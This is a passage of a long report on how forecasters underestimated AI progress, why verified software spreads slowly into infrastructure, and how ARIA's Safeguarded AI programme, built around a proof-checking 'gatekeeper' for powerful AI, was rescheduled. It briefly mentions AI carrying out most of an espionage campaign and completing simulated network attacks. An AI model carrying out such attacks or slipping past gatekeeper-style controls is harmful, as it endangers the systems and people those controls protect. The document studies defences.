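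Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The figures for superforecasters and experts come from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the tournament three years later. The market was closest, but a single trader moved its early price from 58% to 40%, so it probably didn't reflect many people's views.

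Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. In 2025 none did, and both companies' systems solved the same five problems but missed the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes the sixth as much harder than anything any AI had solved, and the other five as no harder than problems AI could already solve. Yudkowsky might have lost the bet if the problems had been harder, even with AI just as good at mathematics. Christiano had allowed for this kind of luck, reasoning that one of the four contests was likely to suit AI.

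One surprise with a forecast probability of 2.3% proves little about a forecaster. But the tournament also covered three tests of language models, and AI did better than expected on all of them. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The four mistakes are related, since anyone who expected slow progress in AI would have been wrong on every question.

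### Who came closest

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts, including his own, against the events of the previous 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
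| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

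Todd expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most people did, but still greatly underestimated it. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, and AI did so ten months later.

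Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, was also slightly too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they raised their estimate to about 75% in July.

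This ranking covers a short period in which AI progress sped up, which favors anyone who always predicts rapid progress. Superforecasters tend to predict slow change, which usually works. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends.

Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread growth in low scores as linear. A score that goes from 2% to 4% in six months will reach 32% two years after it was at 2% if it keeps doubling, but only 10% if it gains two points every six months. Growth has to slow as a score nears 100%, but by then the linear forecast is already far too low.

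People who worked on verification made more accurate forecasts than most. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers in the area expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by about mid-2026, which was roughly right.

### Cyberattack and biology

The growth rates published by the UK's AI Security Institute can serve as a forecast for cyberattacks. Extrapolated from September 2025, the institute's revised rate implied that AI would complete eight-hour tasks in August 2027, while the slower rate it had estimated in November 2025 implied December 2028. Mythos Preview completed such tasks in April 2026, 16 months before the first date and 32 months before the second.

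In biology, AI improved on tests much sooner than forecasters expected, but its progress in laboratories was slower than they expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. It asked, among other things, when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments on paper. Most thought this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

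The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. By their own reasoning, the experts should have put the risk about five times higher.

That reasoning assumed that a model good at answering questions would also be a good guide in a laboratory. The 2025 trial with 153 beginners tested something close to this, and before its results came out Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. The figures are the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks:

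| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, who had been the worst at predicting AI mathematics, came closest on this trial. Virologists, of whom only 17 took part, were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their first forecasts were too high, but these may be too low, since the forecasters had just watched weaker models fail.

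### When both dates move

If a prover and a dangerous AI both arrive early, defenders may be no better or worse off. It depends on *how* the forecasts were wrong, which the invented timetable for the water plants can show. Suppose a planner drew it up in January 2026. The planner expected to wait *P* = 48 months for the prover and *D* = 84 months for the dangerous AI. After the prover arrives, people need *h* = 69 months to specify, prove and install the controllers. The dangerous AI takes *s* = 7 months to reach an attacker. If both waits turn out to be a fraction *f* of what the planner expected, protection arrives late by

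*f* × (*P* − *D*) + *h* − *s* = 62 − 36*f* months.

The browser that updates itself in two months has an *h* of only 23, so its delay is 16 − 36*f*. A negative delay means the browser is protected in time.

| What happens | Water plants | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 26 months late | 20 months in hand |
| Both AIs arrive two years early | 26 months late | 20 months in hand |
| Only the prover arrives two years early | 2 months late | 44 months in hand |
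| Only the dangerous AI arrives two years early | 50 months late | 4 months late |
| Both waits are half as long as forecast | 44 months late | 2 months in hand |
| Both waits are a quarter as long as forecast | 53 months late | 7 months late |

Moving both dates by two years changes nothing. Shrinking both waits to the same fraction *f* of their length is worse for the defenders, because it shortens the gap between the prover and the dangerous AI while the human work takes just as long. The browser is not protected in time if *f* is below 16/36, or about 44%.

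The errors look more like waits cut to a fraction of their predicted length than waits cut by a fixed amount. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a solution to a famous open problem in about 29 years, but it came in 21 months, 6% of that time. For eight-hour cyber tasks, the wait was seven months instead of the predicted 23 or 39, which is 30% or 18% as long. These figures don't establish that mathematics sped up more than cyberattack, which would favour defenders, because a poll of researchers and a trend line are very different kinds of forecast, and the trend line started nine months later, when everyone knew more. Nobody seems to have asked one group of people, on one date, to predict when both a strong prover and a strong attacker would arrive, so we can't tell from the record which side gained.

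### Three proofs by the end of 2027

Forecasts about verified software are rarer. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving predicted that by the end of 2027 there would be formal proofs that

- the compilers clang and gcc are correct,
- Linux has no memory errors, and
- one whole chip inside a major company is correct.

Irving added the caveat that AI might write part of the specifications. This matters least for Linux, since "no memory errors" means much the same for any program. For a compiler, the specification has to define what every C program means, and an AI that inferred those meanings from gcc's code could copy gcc's bugs into the specification.

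Google DeepMind's work on Signal offers one way to handle the problem. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts the specifications with human guidance and other agents write the proofs. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specifications that people approved. Those people still have to notice any mistakes in the draft specifications.

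Nobody appears to have published any of the three proofs by early December 2026, but there has been some progress towards each.

**Compilers.** CompCert showed long ago that people can verify a C compiler if they design it for the purpose. In November, *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) introduced a tool from MIT that can take a compiler for a language it has never processed and prove it correct without hints. The tool uses e-graphs, which compactly store many equivalent versions of the same expression. It seems to be the first general tool of its kind, but a compiler for a new research language is far simpler than gcc. This prediction also now matters less, since proofs about binaries, like the one Leip announced, don't depend on the compiler.

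Anthropic has proved that the Linux kernel's copy of zlib follows its standard. Zlib is a small, self-contained part of the kernel's roughly 40 million lines. If effort grows with the square of code size, Linux can't be verified by the deadline unless engineers can divide it into many nearly independent pieces.

The closest news to the prediction about a chip concerns design, not proof. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports a processor called Frostbite that did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simpler kind of core. The tests took place before anyone had made the chip, and the company is a start-up, whereas the prediction is about a major company. The prediction may also be hard to score, because a large chipmaker could finish such a proof and keep it private.

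Linux looks the least likely of the three, because it is enormous and has the kind of concurrency that AI has not yet verified on a large scale. A compiler suits current methods better, since it reads one file and writes another, but gcc and clang are also very large. Thirteen months is a short time, but by October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem had far exceeded the speed-up that the Strange Attractor essay forecast early that year.

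### From mathematics to protected systems

Forecasters who underestimated AI mathematics have good reason to expect cheap proofs sooner than they had predicted. Programs that prove theorems and programs that verify software use the same proof-checking kernels and much the same training, and both advanced within the same few months of 2026.

Cheap proofs solve only part of the problem. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification isn't widespread: missing tools, high cost, and the risk that nobody will adopt the verified code. Better AI has cut the cost and can help build the tools. But COBOL, an old language still common in finance and government, may not even have an exact mathematical definition of what its programs mean, and its many dialects would make one hard to write.

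Kleppmann expected AI to automate proof-writing within a few years, and much of that happened within one. Kleppmann also predicted that verification would go mainstream, but gave no date. Kleppmann argued that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear the cost of the bugs, and that AI would make proofs cheaper. Users would still bear the cost of the bugs, however.

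The 2022 tournament is also a reason for caution about physical equipment, because its forecasters made the opposite error there and expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 a kilogram, and it cost $7.50. The comparison with a water plant's controller is loose, because a controller is much cheaper than a carbon-capture plant, but installing a controller also takes money, permits and people on site.

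A planner who learned only from mathematics would expect every step to finish sooner than forecast, including installation. The tournament suggests keeping the estimate for installation unchanged or lengthening it. If both waits in the invented timetable were half as long as forecast but installation took 60 months instead of 48, the water plants would be protected 56 months too late.

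## Why available verification tools go unused in critical infrastructure

The invented timetable allows 48 months to install the new water controllers, although their software already exists. Verified software has often taken longer to come into use. In 2017 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, showed that verified software could protect a helicopter from hackers. In 2025 the agency was still trying to get the method into wide use.

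### Attacking a helicopter in flight

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme began in 2011. Kathleen Fisher, who started it, explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed tools on a small quadcopter they could all work on, and that Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter only Boeing could work on. According to Computerworld, the project that covered both aircraft cost US$18 million over four and a half years.

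DARPA first hired a red team, professional hackers who test a system by attacking it. In 2013 the team broke into the unmodified helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that Boeing's engineers had been confident it was immune.

The helicopter has a flight computer, which does the flying, and a mission computer, which runs the camera and talks to the ground. The mission computer ran one large program on Linux, so a break-in anywhere exposed everything on it. Boeing's engineers changed this in four steps:

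1. They ran the existing program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of the verified kernel seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split the program among several virtual machines and let these exchange only the messages they needed.
3. They rewrote the most important parts, including the encryption and the link to the ground, as small separate programs. The camera software stayed on Linux in a virtual machine of its own.
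4. They worked out what the whole design guaranteed if an attacker controlled the camera.

The proofs covered much less than the whole helicopter. The main one shows that seL4 stops each part of the software from reading or changing another part's data without permission. The engineers wrote the new parts in Ivory, a language that prevents crashes and memory errors but doesn't ensure that the code does the right thing. The network code was ordinary C. An attacker who took it over could tamper with messages, but the encryption program would reject them. An informal argument connected these proofs to the helicopter's security. DARPA reports that researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods", a phrase that covers guarantees of very different strength.

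The red team then had six weeks to break into the modified helicopter and failed. DARPA next gave them control of the camera's virtual machine, but they couldn't get out of it. Finally, they attacked in flight, with two test pilots on board. They had all the code and documentation, and they used both the camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, an interview from December 2025, Fisher recalls that the attackers kept crashing the camera's software and the rest of the system kept restarting it. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

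In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' convention, where nobody broke into it either, according to Gernot (2021). These demanding tests are good evidence that the design resists attacks through software. But DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) goes too far in suggesting that nobody can hack software with such a proof. Fisher thinks someone probably could hack the aircraft, most likely through the hardware.

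### Eight years later

DARPA has since used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. But in April 2025 it wrote that the complexity of verified software had until recently kept the defence industry from adopting it widely. That June it announced a scheme to "kick-start" adoption, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025). The Air Force had begun to retrofit one in-service aircraft, the MQ-9 Reaper drone.

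Collins Aerospace (2025) reported running unmodified software for a team of surveillance drones in a virtual machine on seL4, using real hardware in a simulated mission. This is close to the first of Boeing's four steps, but it was still a demonstration.

DARPA blames a steep learning curve, unpolished tools and computer science courses that leave out formal methods, but these can't be the whole explanation. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that Boeing's own engineers, not verification researchers, did most of the rebuilding, and that engineers can now build such systems for less than traditional testing costs. If that is right, a shortage of experts and money shouldn't have held formal methods back for eight years. *DARPA promueve métodos formales para prevenir los desastres cibernéticos*, an article about DARPA's campaign, points to funding and to priorities within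 the military services.

Another reason the method spreads slowly is that each system's software has to be taken apart separately. Boeing had to rearrange the entire mission computer, and the next aircraft will have different software. DARPA now pays toolmakers to work alongside defence contractors and pays for red teams to attack each system before and after the change, according to MeriTalk.

### Small parts and whole systems

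A verified part that fits into existing software can spread much faster. In 2016, Microsoft Research began Project Everest, in which about 25 researchers and engineers set out to verify the software behind secure web connections. They planned to release it in pieces so that nobody would have to replace everything at once.

Project Everest's most successful piece is HACL\*, a library of cryptographic routines. The researchers write and verify it in the specialised language F\*, and a tool then translates it into ordinary C, which other programmers can use without learning F\*. Firefox and Windows included Everest code within three years of the project's start. The paper *Project Everest*, by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, lists the Linux kernel, Python and the WireGuard private network among the later users of its cryptography. Two of the routines were the fastest available when they came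 out, even compared with unverified code.

According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, even HACL\* was harder to adopt in Firefox because its generated code didn't match the browser's conventions for naming and layout. Python sometimes uses HACL\* only as a backup for OpenSSL, which is unverified but is the most widely used library for secure connections. CPython's notes explain that HACL\*'s version of HMAC, a method for detecting altered messages, runs only when OpenSSL's version is missing or switched off.

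Everest also tried to replace a much larger part of OpenSSL with miTLS, an implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Researchers developed miTLS over ten years. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses it as its main example of verified code that few people adopted. The functions miTLS offers differ from OpenSSL's, so programmers would have to rewrite their applications to use it.

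But miTLS is a weaker example than it looks, because the verified product was never finished. Ahman and colleagues explain that the first version wasn't meant for practical use. In the second, the team verified the part that carries data but not the handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on keys. The team was large, its priorities shifted, and the proof of the handshake stayed on paper. Early versions of a Windows networking component used the unverified handshake. A later project, Bert13, completed a proof for a Rust implementation of TLS.

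EverParse, Everest's other success, proved more useful than anyone had expected. It generates verified parsers, the routines that read incoming data and check its format. DARPA estimates that roughly 80% of publicly listed software vulnerabilities involve parsing. Since 2021, EverParse's parsers have checked the headers of every message passing through the virtual network of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The researchers worked closely with the Windows engineers who needed the parsers, and together they first had to work out what the existing formats were.

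### Amazon verifies what it already runs

Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, avoids much of the delay because it verifies its own software. Byron Cook, who joined in 2014 and leads this work, describes it in the interview with Fisher. Amazon wrote its own implementation of TLS, uses it throughout the company, and proves the handshake correct with a fully automatic tool. It has also verified the program that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud, which makes more than a billion decisions a second.

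In these cases the adoption lag is close to zero. Amazon owns the code, employs the people who prove it, and can install a new version without asking anyone else. It also benefits directly, because customers who want to put sensitive data in the cloud ask how they can know it is safe. Some Amazon teams still choose not to use formal methods, because they face less serious threats. Cook works for Amazon and is describing its successes, so the account may leave out projects that stalled.

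| Verified software | When | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS software | Flight test in February 2017 | A few military vehicles; Reaper retrofit under way in 2025 |
| HACL\* | Project began in 2016; some code in Firefox and Windows within three years | Firefox, Linux, Python, WireGuard |
| EverParse | In Azure since 2021 | Every message on Azure's virtual network |
| miTLS | Second version began in 2016; proof unfinished | Early versions of one Windows component |
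| Amazon's TLS and access rules | Developed after 2014 | Throughout Amazon's cloud |

In the successful verification projects, few organizations separate the people who prove the code from the people who run it. A water company, at the other extreme, buys its controllers from a supplier, which may have bought the operating system from another company, and none of the three may employ anyone who can read a proof.

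### Where adoption stalls

Concerns about speed can keep verification tools from being used. Programs compiled with CompCert, a verified C compiler, can run more slowly because it leaves out some optimizations that other compilers use but nobody has verified. Cook remembers an employer that moved its device drivers into the least protected part of the system because some games ran slowly. But some verified software, such as HACL\* and seL4, is very fast.

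**Maintenance.** Even an update that looks trivial can require repairing the proof. Cook explains that renaming a variable can make an automatic prover take 400 seconds instead of three, or never finish. Everest shows that a team can cope with this. Researchers have kept its 1.3 million lines of source working for years, and checking them takes about two hours. Verified code still needs updates. In October 2025, CPython adopted a new version of HACL\* to fix a memory leak, a failure to release memory after use. The proofs cover memory safety, correct results and the protection of secrets, but a program can have all three properties and still leak memory.

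Few suppliers of pumps and valves could hire enough trained staff to verify their systems. Bhargavan, one of Everest's researchers, estimates that each verified component of TLS takes many person-years of work by doctoral students. Cook thinks there was about one verification expert for every engineer on the team that verified Amazon's newest hypervisor, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart.

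Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, grades the security of products. Even the least formal part of the HACMS proofs about seL4 was more formal than the scheme's top grade requires, so a supplier can't earn a higher grade by proving more. DARPA hopes proofs will speed up official approval by supplying some of the evidence automatically. Certification would then be a reason to verify rather than an obstacle, but only if officials accept proofs as evidence.

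Operators of critical infrastructure have to keep it running, so they can be extremely reluctant to install even urgent security patches, let alone new software. This caution is sometimes right, as it was for companies whose computers missed CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 and didn't crash. A browser can update itself overnight and go back to the old version if something breaks, but a failed update at a water plant may mean staff have to run the pumps by hand.

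In surveys, practitioners mainly cite practical difficulties. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) surveyed people who build and audit zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Security tools were rated as helpful by 57% of developers and 67% of auditors. The main barriers to using them were the effort of fitting them into existing work and writing specifications, and the limited range of programming languages they support. These practitioners handle money and already think mathematically, so the barriers are probably higher for a hospital. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study in industry and universities, found that people were held back by too little expertise, tools that are hard to use, and poor performance, much as an earlier survey of experts had found.

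### Which delays AI can shorten

AI can already do some of this work. When a program changes, AI can try to repair its proof. It can also rewrite verified code to offer the same functions as the library it replaces, which would have removed one of the main obstacles to adopting miTLS. Cook finds that programmers at Amazon can now work with an AI model on proofs that used to need a specialist.

Translation into safer languages could help even more. Bhargavan reports that proving memory safety takes 90% of the time spent verifying C and assembly code. Rust guarantees most memory safety automatically. If switching to Rust removed all of the memory safety work, the same team could verify ten times as much code. DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to translate C into Rust automatically. However, somebody has to show that the new program does what the old one did, and cautious organisations may refuse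 to replace code that works.

AI can do much less about budgets, contracts and caution. Suppose the 48 months for the water plants divide as follows, using numbers that are invented, like the rest of the timetable.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agree a budget and choose a supplier | 10 months | 10 months |
| Adapt the controller to each plant's pumps and sensors | 8 | 1 |
| Get the regulator's approval | 6 | 6 |
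| Try the controller at one plant for a full year | 12 | 12 |
| Fit it at the other plants during planned shutdowns | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **48** | **41** |

AI does the technical work eight times as fast, but the plants are still protected 19 months too late, down from 26 without AI. To meet the 22-month installation deadline, the country would have to save another 19 months on contracts, approval, the trial and the shutdowns.

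Some of those steps could take less time if people trusted the proof. For example, a regulator might accept a shorter trial. But the trial is partly there to test whether the world model is right, which a proof can't establish. Liability also gives managers a reason to wait. If a manager approves a new controller and it fails, people will blame that manager. A manager who keeps the old one and is attacked can point out that everyone else had kept theirs.

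### Who pays for shared software

Much of the world's infrastructure relies on free, open-source libraries such as OpenSSL, which small groups of people maintain. Suppose verifying one of these libraries costs $5 million and would save 1,000 companies $20,000 each. Together they would save $20 million, four times the cost. But a company that paid alone would lose $4.98 million, while the others got the same protection for free. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Each company does best by waiting for another to pay, so perhaps none will.

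A very large user may save enough from verification to justify paying for it alone. A cloud company that stood to save $6 million itself would pay the $5 million cost regardless of who else benefited. This may be part of the reason Amazon and Microsoft have verified so much and water companies so little.

Cheaper proofs help, but in this example a hundredfold drop in cost would still leave a price of $50,000, more than any one of the 1,000 companies would save. A company would gain by paying alone only if the cost fell more than 250-fold. The speed-ups of autumn 2026 may have been that large for some libraries, and Anthropic and Theorem verified code from 123 libraries without waiting for the users to pay.

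That settles who pays for the first proof, but someone also has to keep it up to date. The maintainers, who get none of the $20 million, would have to run the prover after every change, investigate failed proofs, and perhaps reject a popular feature because nobody can verify it. AI can do much of the repair, but somebody still has to pay for the computing and read the specification when it changes. Subsidies could cover these costs.

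### Whether attacks have changed demand

Fisher said in December 2025 that rewriting critical software had become a question of motivation more than technology. In Fisher's view, cyberattacks had gradually got worse for about 20 years, and society had put up with them. Fisher's hopeful precedent is the year 2000 problem, when organisations repaired programs that stored years as two digits before they could misread the date. But everyone knew that deadline years in advance, while a water company can't know when it will be attacked.

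A demonstration can persuade people who doubt a warning. In Cook's account, one of three engineers shown a possible flaw agrees that it is a bug, the other two insist it could never happen, and only a working exploit ends the argument. The 2013 break-in had a similar effect on Boeing. AI that writes exploits cheaply could therefore speed up adoption, if companies use it on their own systems before attackers do.

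Attacks don't always create demand for proofs, though. After the PHP flaws of October 2026, operators relied on patches and shutdowns, but a water plant can't go offline for long. DARPA also cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that gained access to American telecommunications and utilities. The group used tools already present on its victims' networks, and verifying such a tool doesn't stop an intruder from using it.

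The clearest signs of new interest come from security advisers and vendors rather than utilities. Galois began promoting AI-assisted verification more urgently after AI models started finding large numbers of bugs, but it still describes the available tools as fragmented and hard to deploy. *AI Security Priorities* ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda. In June 2026 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) put the study up for public discussion.

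RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) followed in August with a plan for data centres that protect AI models from the most capable foreign governments. The plan combines formal methods, strict separation between parts of the system and one-way data links. RAND argues that companies could build such centres now with proven technology. This is a proposal rather than a customer's order, but AI data centres have several advantages over water plants as a place to start. Their owners are rich, employ many programmers and have valuable secrets to protect. They are also building new centres, so they can choose verified software before anything depends on unverified software.

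## Planned research schedules against short AI timelines

Research programmes fix their schedules years ahead. ARIA, the British research agency, launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with plans that ran to the end of 2027. Less than two years later, it cancelled a grant worth about 30% of the budget because AI had advanced faster than the agency had assumed.

### The gatekeeper

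David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety* (2024). The thesis starts with a complaint about how companies test AI. They put a finite list of questions to a model, estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and release it if the rate is low enough. They may also ask experts to provoke unsafe answers. Neither method gives much assurance about questions that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a proof of a broader statement before an AI could act:

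*for every plausible starting condition, the probability of unsafe behaviour is at most p.*

A "gatekeeper" would enforce this in four steps:

1. AI models and human experts write a world model of the setting and a specification of the acceptable risk. People review every change, much as programmers review code.
2. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a narrower system for one job, such as balancing a power grid, and favours versions that are easy to verify.
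3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the narrow system meets the specification.
4. A verified program checks the proof. Only a system whose proof passes goes into use.

One specification in the thesis requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. On its own, this rule would accept the water controller that never adds chlorine, since that controller does nothing. The plan therefore also calls for specifications that define success at the task.

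Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and aimed each at a common objection.

| Area | Objection | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A language and tools for world models, specifications and proofs |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete with ordinary AI | A certified controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
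| Applications | Nobody would use such AI | An organisation that runs it in practice |

The most ambitious hope was that, if the demonstrations worked, rival countries and companies would agree to use their most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Such an agreement is stable only if nobody gains by leaving it. In the thesis's simplified model, this depends on how long the participants must wait for unrestricted AI to become safe and how much they earn in the meantime. Dalrymple aimed for a wait of less than 15 years, ending before 2039 if counted from the launch, during which participants would earn more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

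### Seventeen months to choose a team

In August 2024, ARIA began looking for an organisation to run the machine-learning area (ARIA, 2024). It wanted a single non-profit with strict security, because the same techniques could help people misuse AI. In April 2025, it offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals (ARIA, 2025). Its final call, in June, invited bids by 1 October for one £18 million award, for work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

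Choosing the team for the 24-month project would therefore have taken about 17 months. The British government institute later estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about 12-fold in 17 months. The June call made some allowance for this by requiring applicants to explain how they would use AI to speed up their own research, and to predict their results while accounting for general improvements in AI.

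The timeline below combines that call's milestones with what ARIA did and what AI achieved.

| Date | Safeguarded AI programme | AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Dalrymple publishes the thesis | |
| July–August 2024 | ARIA seeks physical applications and a machine-learning team | Silver standard at the Mathematical Olympiad |
| June–July 2025 | ARIA opens the £18 million competition | Gold standard at the Olympiad |
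| September–November 2025 | ARIA stops the competition | AI does most of the work in an espionage campaign |
| April–May 2026 | New thesis and a £20 million cybersecurity call | Mythos Preview completes a simulated network attack |
| July 2026 | Planned: pick two to four physical applications (dropped) | |
| September 2026 | Planned: finish defining the modelling language; start the first security projects | Navier–Stokes problem solved |
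| October–November 2026 | | Proofs about 123 software libraries and Signal's test program |
| August–September 2027 | Planned: finish the tools | |
| End of 2027 | Planned: physical products or pilots (dropped); programme ends | Human-level AI, in the forecast that Goldhaber and Omohundro cited |

Even if the original plan had stayed on schedule, it would have been late for many physical systems. A water controller certified at the end of 2027 would not have been fully installed until the end of 2031, because the invented timetable allows 48 months for installation.

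### Why ARIA stopped the competition

In a November 2025 ARIA interview, Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than expected. With the deadline close, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer (CTO) that the competition would probably end without a winner. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable now that many of the skills it was supposed to develop would "come online soon by default". The CTO asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

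This reasoning was right about finding proofs, as the software proofs of late 2026 showed. It was less clearly right about world models, because people still supplied the equations when AI found stability certificates for physical systems.

It is weakest for the training step, in which developers shape an AI system so that someone can prove things about it. The outputs of neural networks are hard to bound, as Omohundro shows with a small example in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1, and a program calculates *x* − *x*. The answer is always 0. But a simple method that tracks only the range of each quantity treats the two *x*'s as if they could differ, so it gives a range from −1 (0 − 1) to 1 (1 − 0). A large network performs billions of operations, and these errors can grow until the bound is useless.

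Better methods keep track of how the quantities are related, but they can take far longer to run. Omohundro would avoid the problem by having the large AI write a simpler program or control policy and prove that safe instead. One reader replied that this was almost certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if people required it for every dangerous application. Work in the machine-learning area was supposed to test this objection. AI companies have little reason to run the test by default because they can sell models without proofs.

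### The second thesis

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. In May, Ammann published a new thesis that moved the £18 million into proof tools. Today's proof assistants suit people working on text files. The new tools should let many AI agents work on the same proofs in parallel, store every branch of the work, and keep the proofs up to date as the models change.

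Fast AI progress could overtake this plan too. The Prove2Me platform, which Anthropic's agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem a few months later, already does part of what ARIA wants. But ARIA's tools are also meant to handle probabilities, physical systems and neural networks, which a platform for pure mathematics doesn't need to cover.

Cancelling the machine-learning organisation also left a gap in maintenance. Under the June 2025 plan, the organisation would have taken over maintaining the finished tools in autumn 2027. Ammann's thesis lists their upkeep as an open question.

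ARIA also changed its plans for the applications. It had planned to spend £5.4 million on about ten exploratory projects and then about £8 million on the best two to four. It let the exploratory projects finish but dropped the second round. One exploratory team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

ARIA explains on its programme page that it had hoped to show that people could get the benefits of powerful AI through a gatekeeper at much lower risk than through a general chatbot. That would greatly reduce the danger if companies kept the riskiest models to themselves, an assumption ARIA now considers false. If anyone can download a dangerous model, an attacker can use it without a gatekeeper, so the rest of society has to be able to withstand the attack.

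In August 2024, ARIA left verified software out of its call for applications, on the grounds that AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, whereas ARIA's mission is to fund things that people think can't be done. Twenty-one months later, it reversed that decision and made verified software the first priority.

ARIA's cybersecurity call offers £20 million to three to six teams that build and verify important software, and to one independent team that attacks it. One suggested target is the software that decides which devices may join a private network. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks, the attackers have one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and picking a harder target. About eight cycles fit before the projects end in November 2027. Because the plan calls for reassessing what AI can do every two months, it doesn't need a forecast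 of AI two years ahead.

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), which promotes the call, compares the task to fixing the Y2K bug. The call itself describes a more limited role for proofs. It estimates that attacks on code alone, without deception, compromised suppliers or similar methods, account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave most of the cost.

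Companies were moving even faster: ARIA's first cycle was due to end in late October 2026, days after Anthropic published its proofs for 239 entry points. In early December ARIA was still promising on its funding page to name the winning teams "in the coming months", so outsiders can't yet judge what the first cycles produced. ARIA's projects may add something the companies' proofs lack, because each team has to face independent attackers and show how its software could come into use.

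### Planning for human-level AI in 2027

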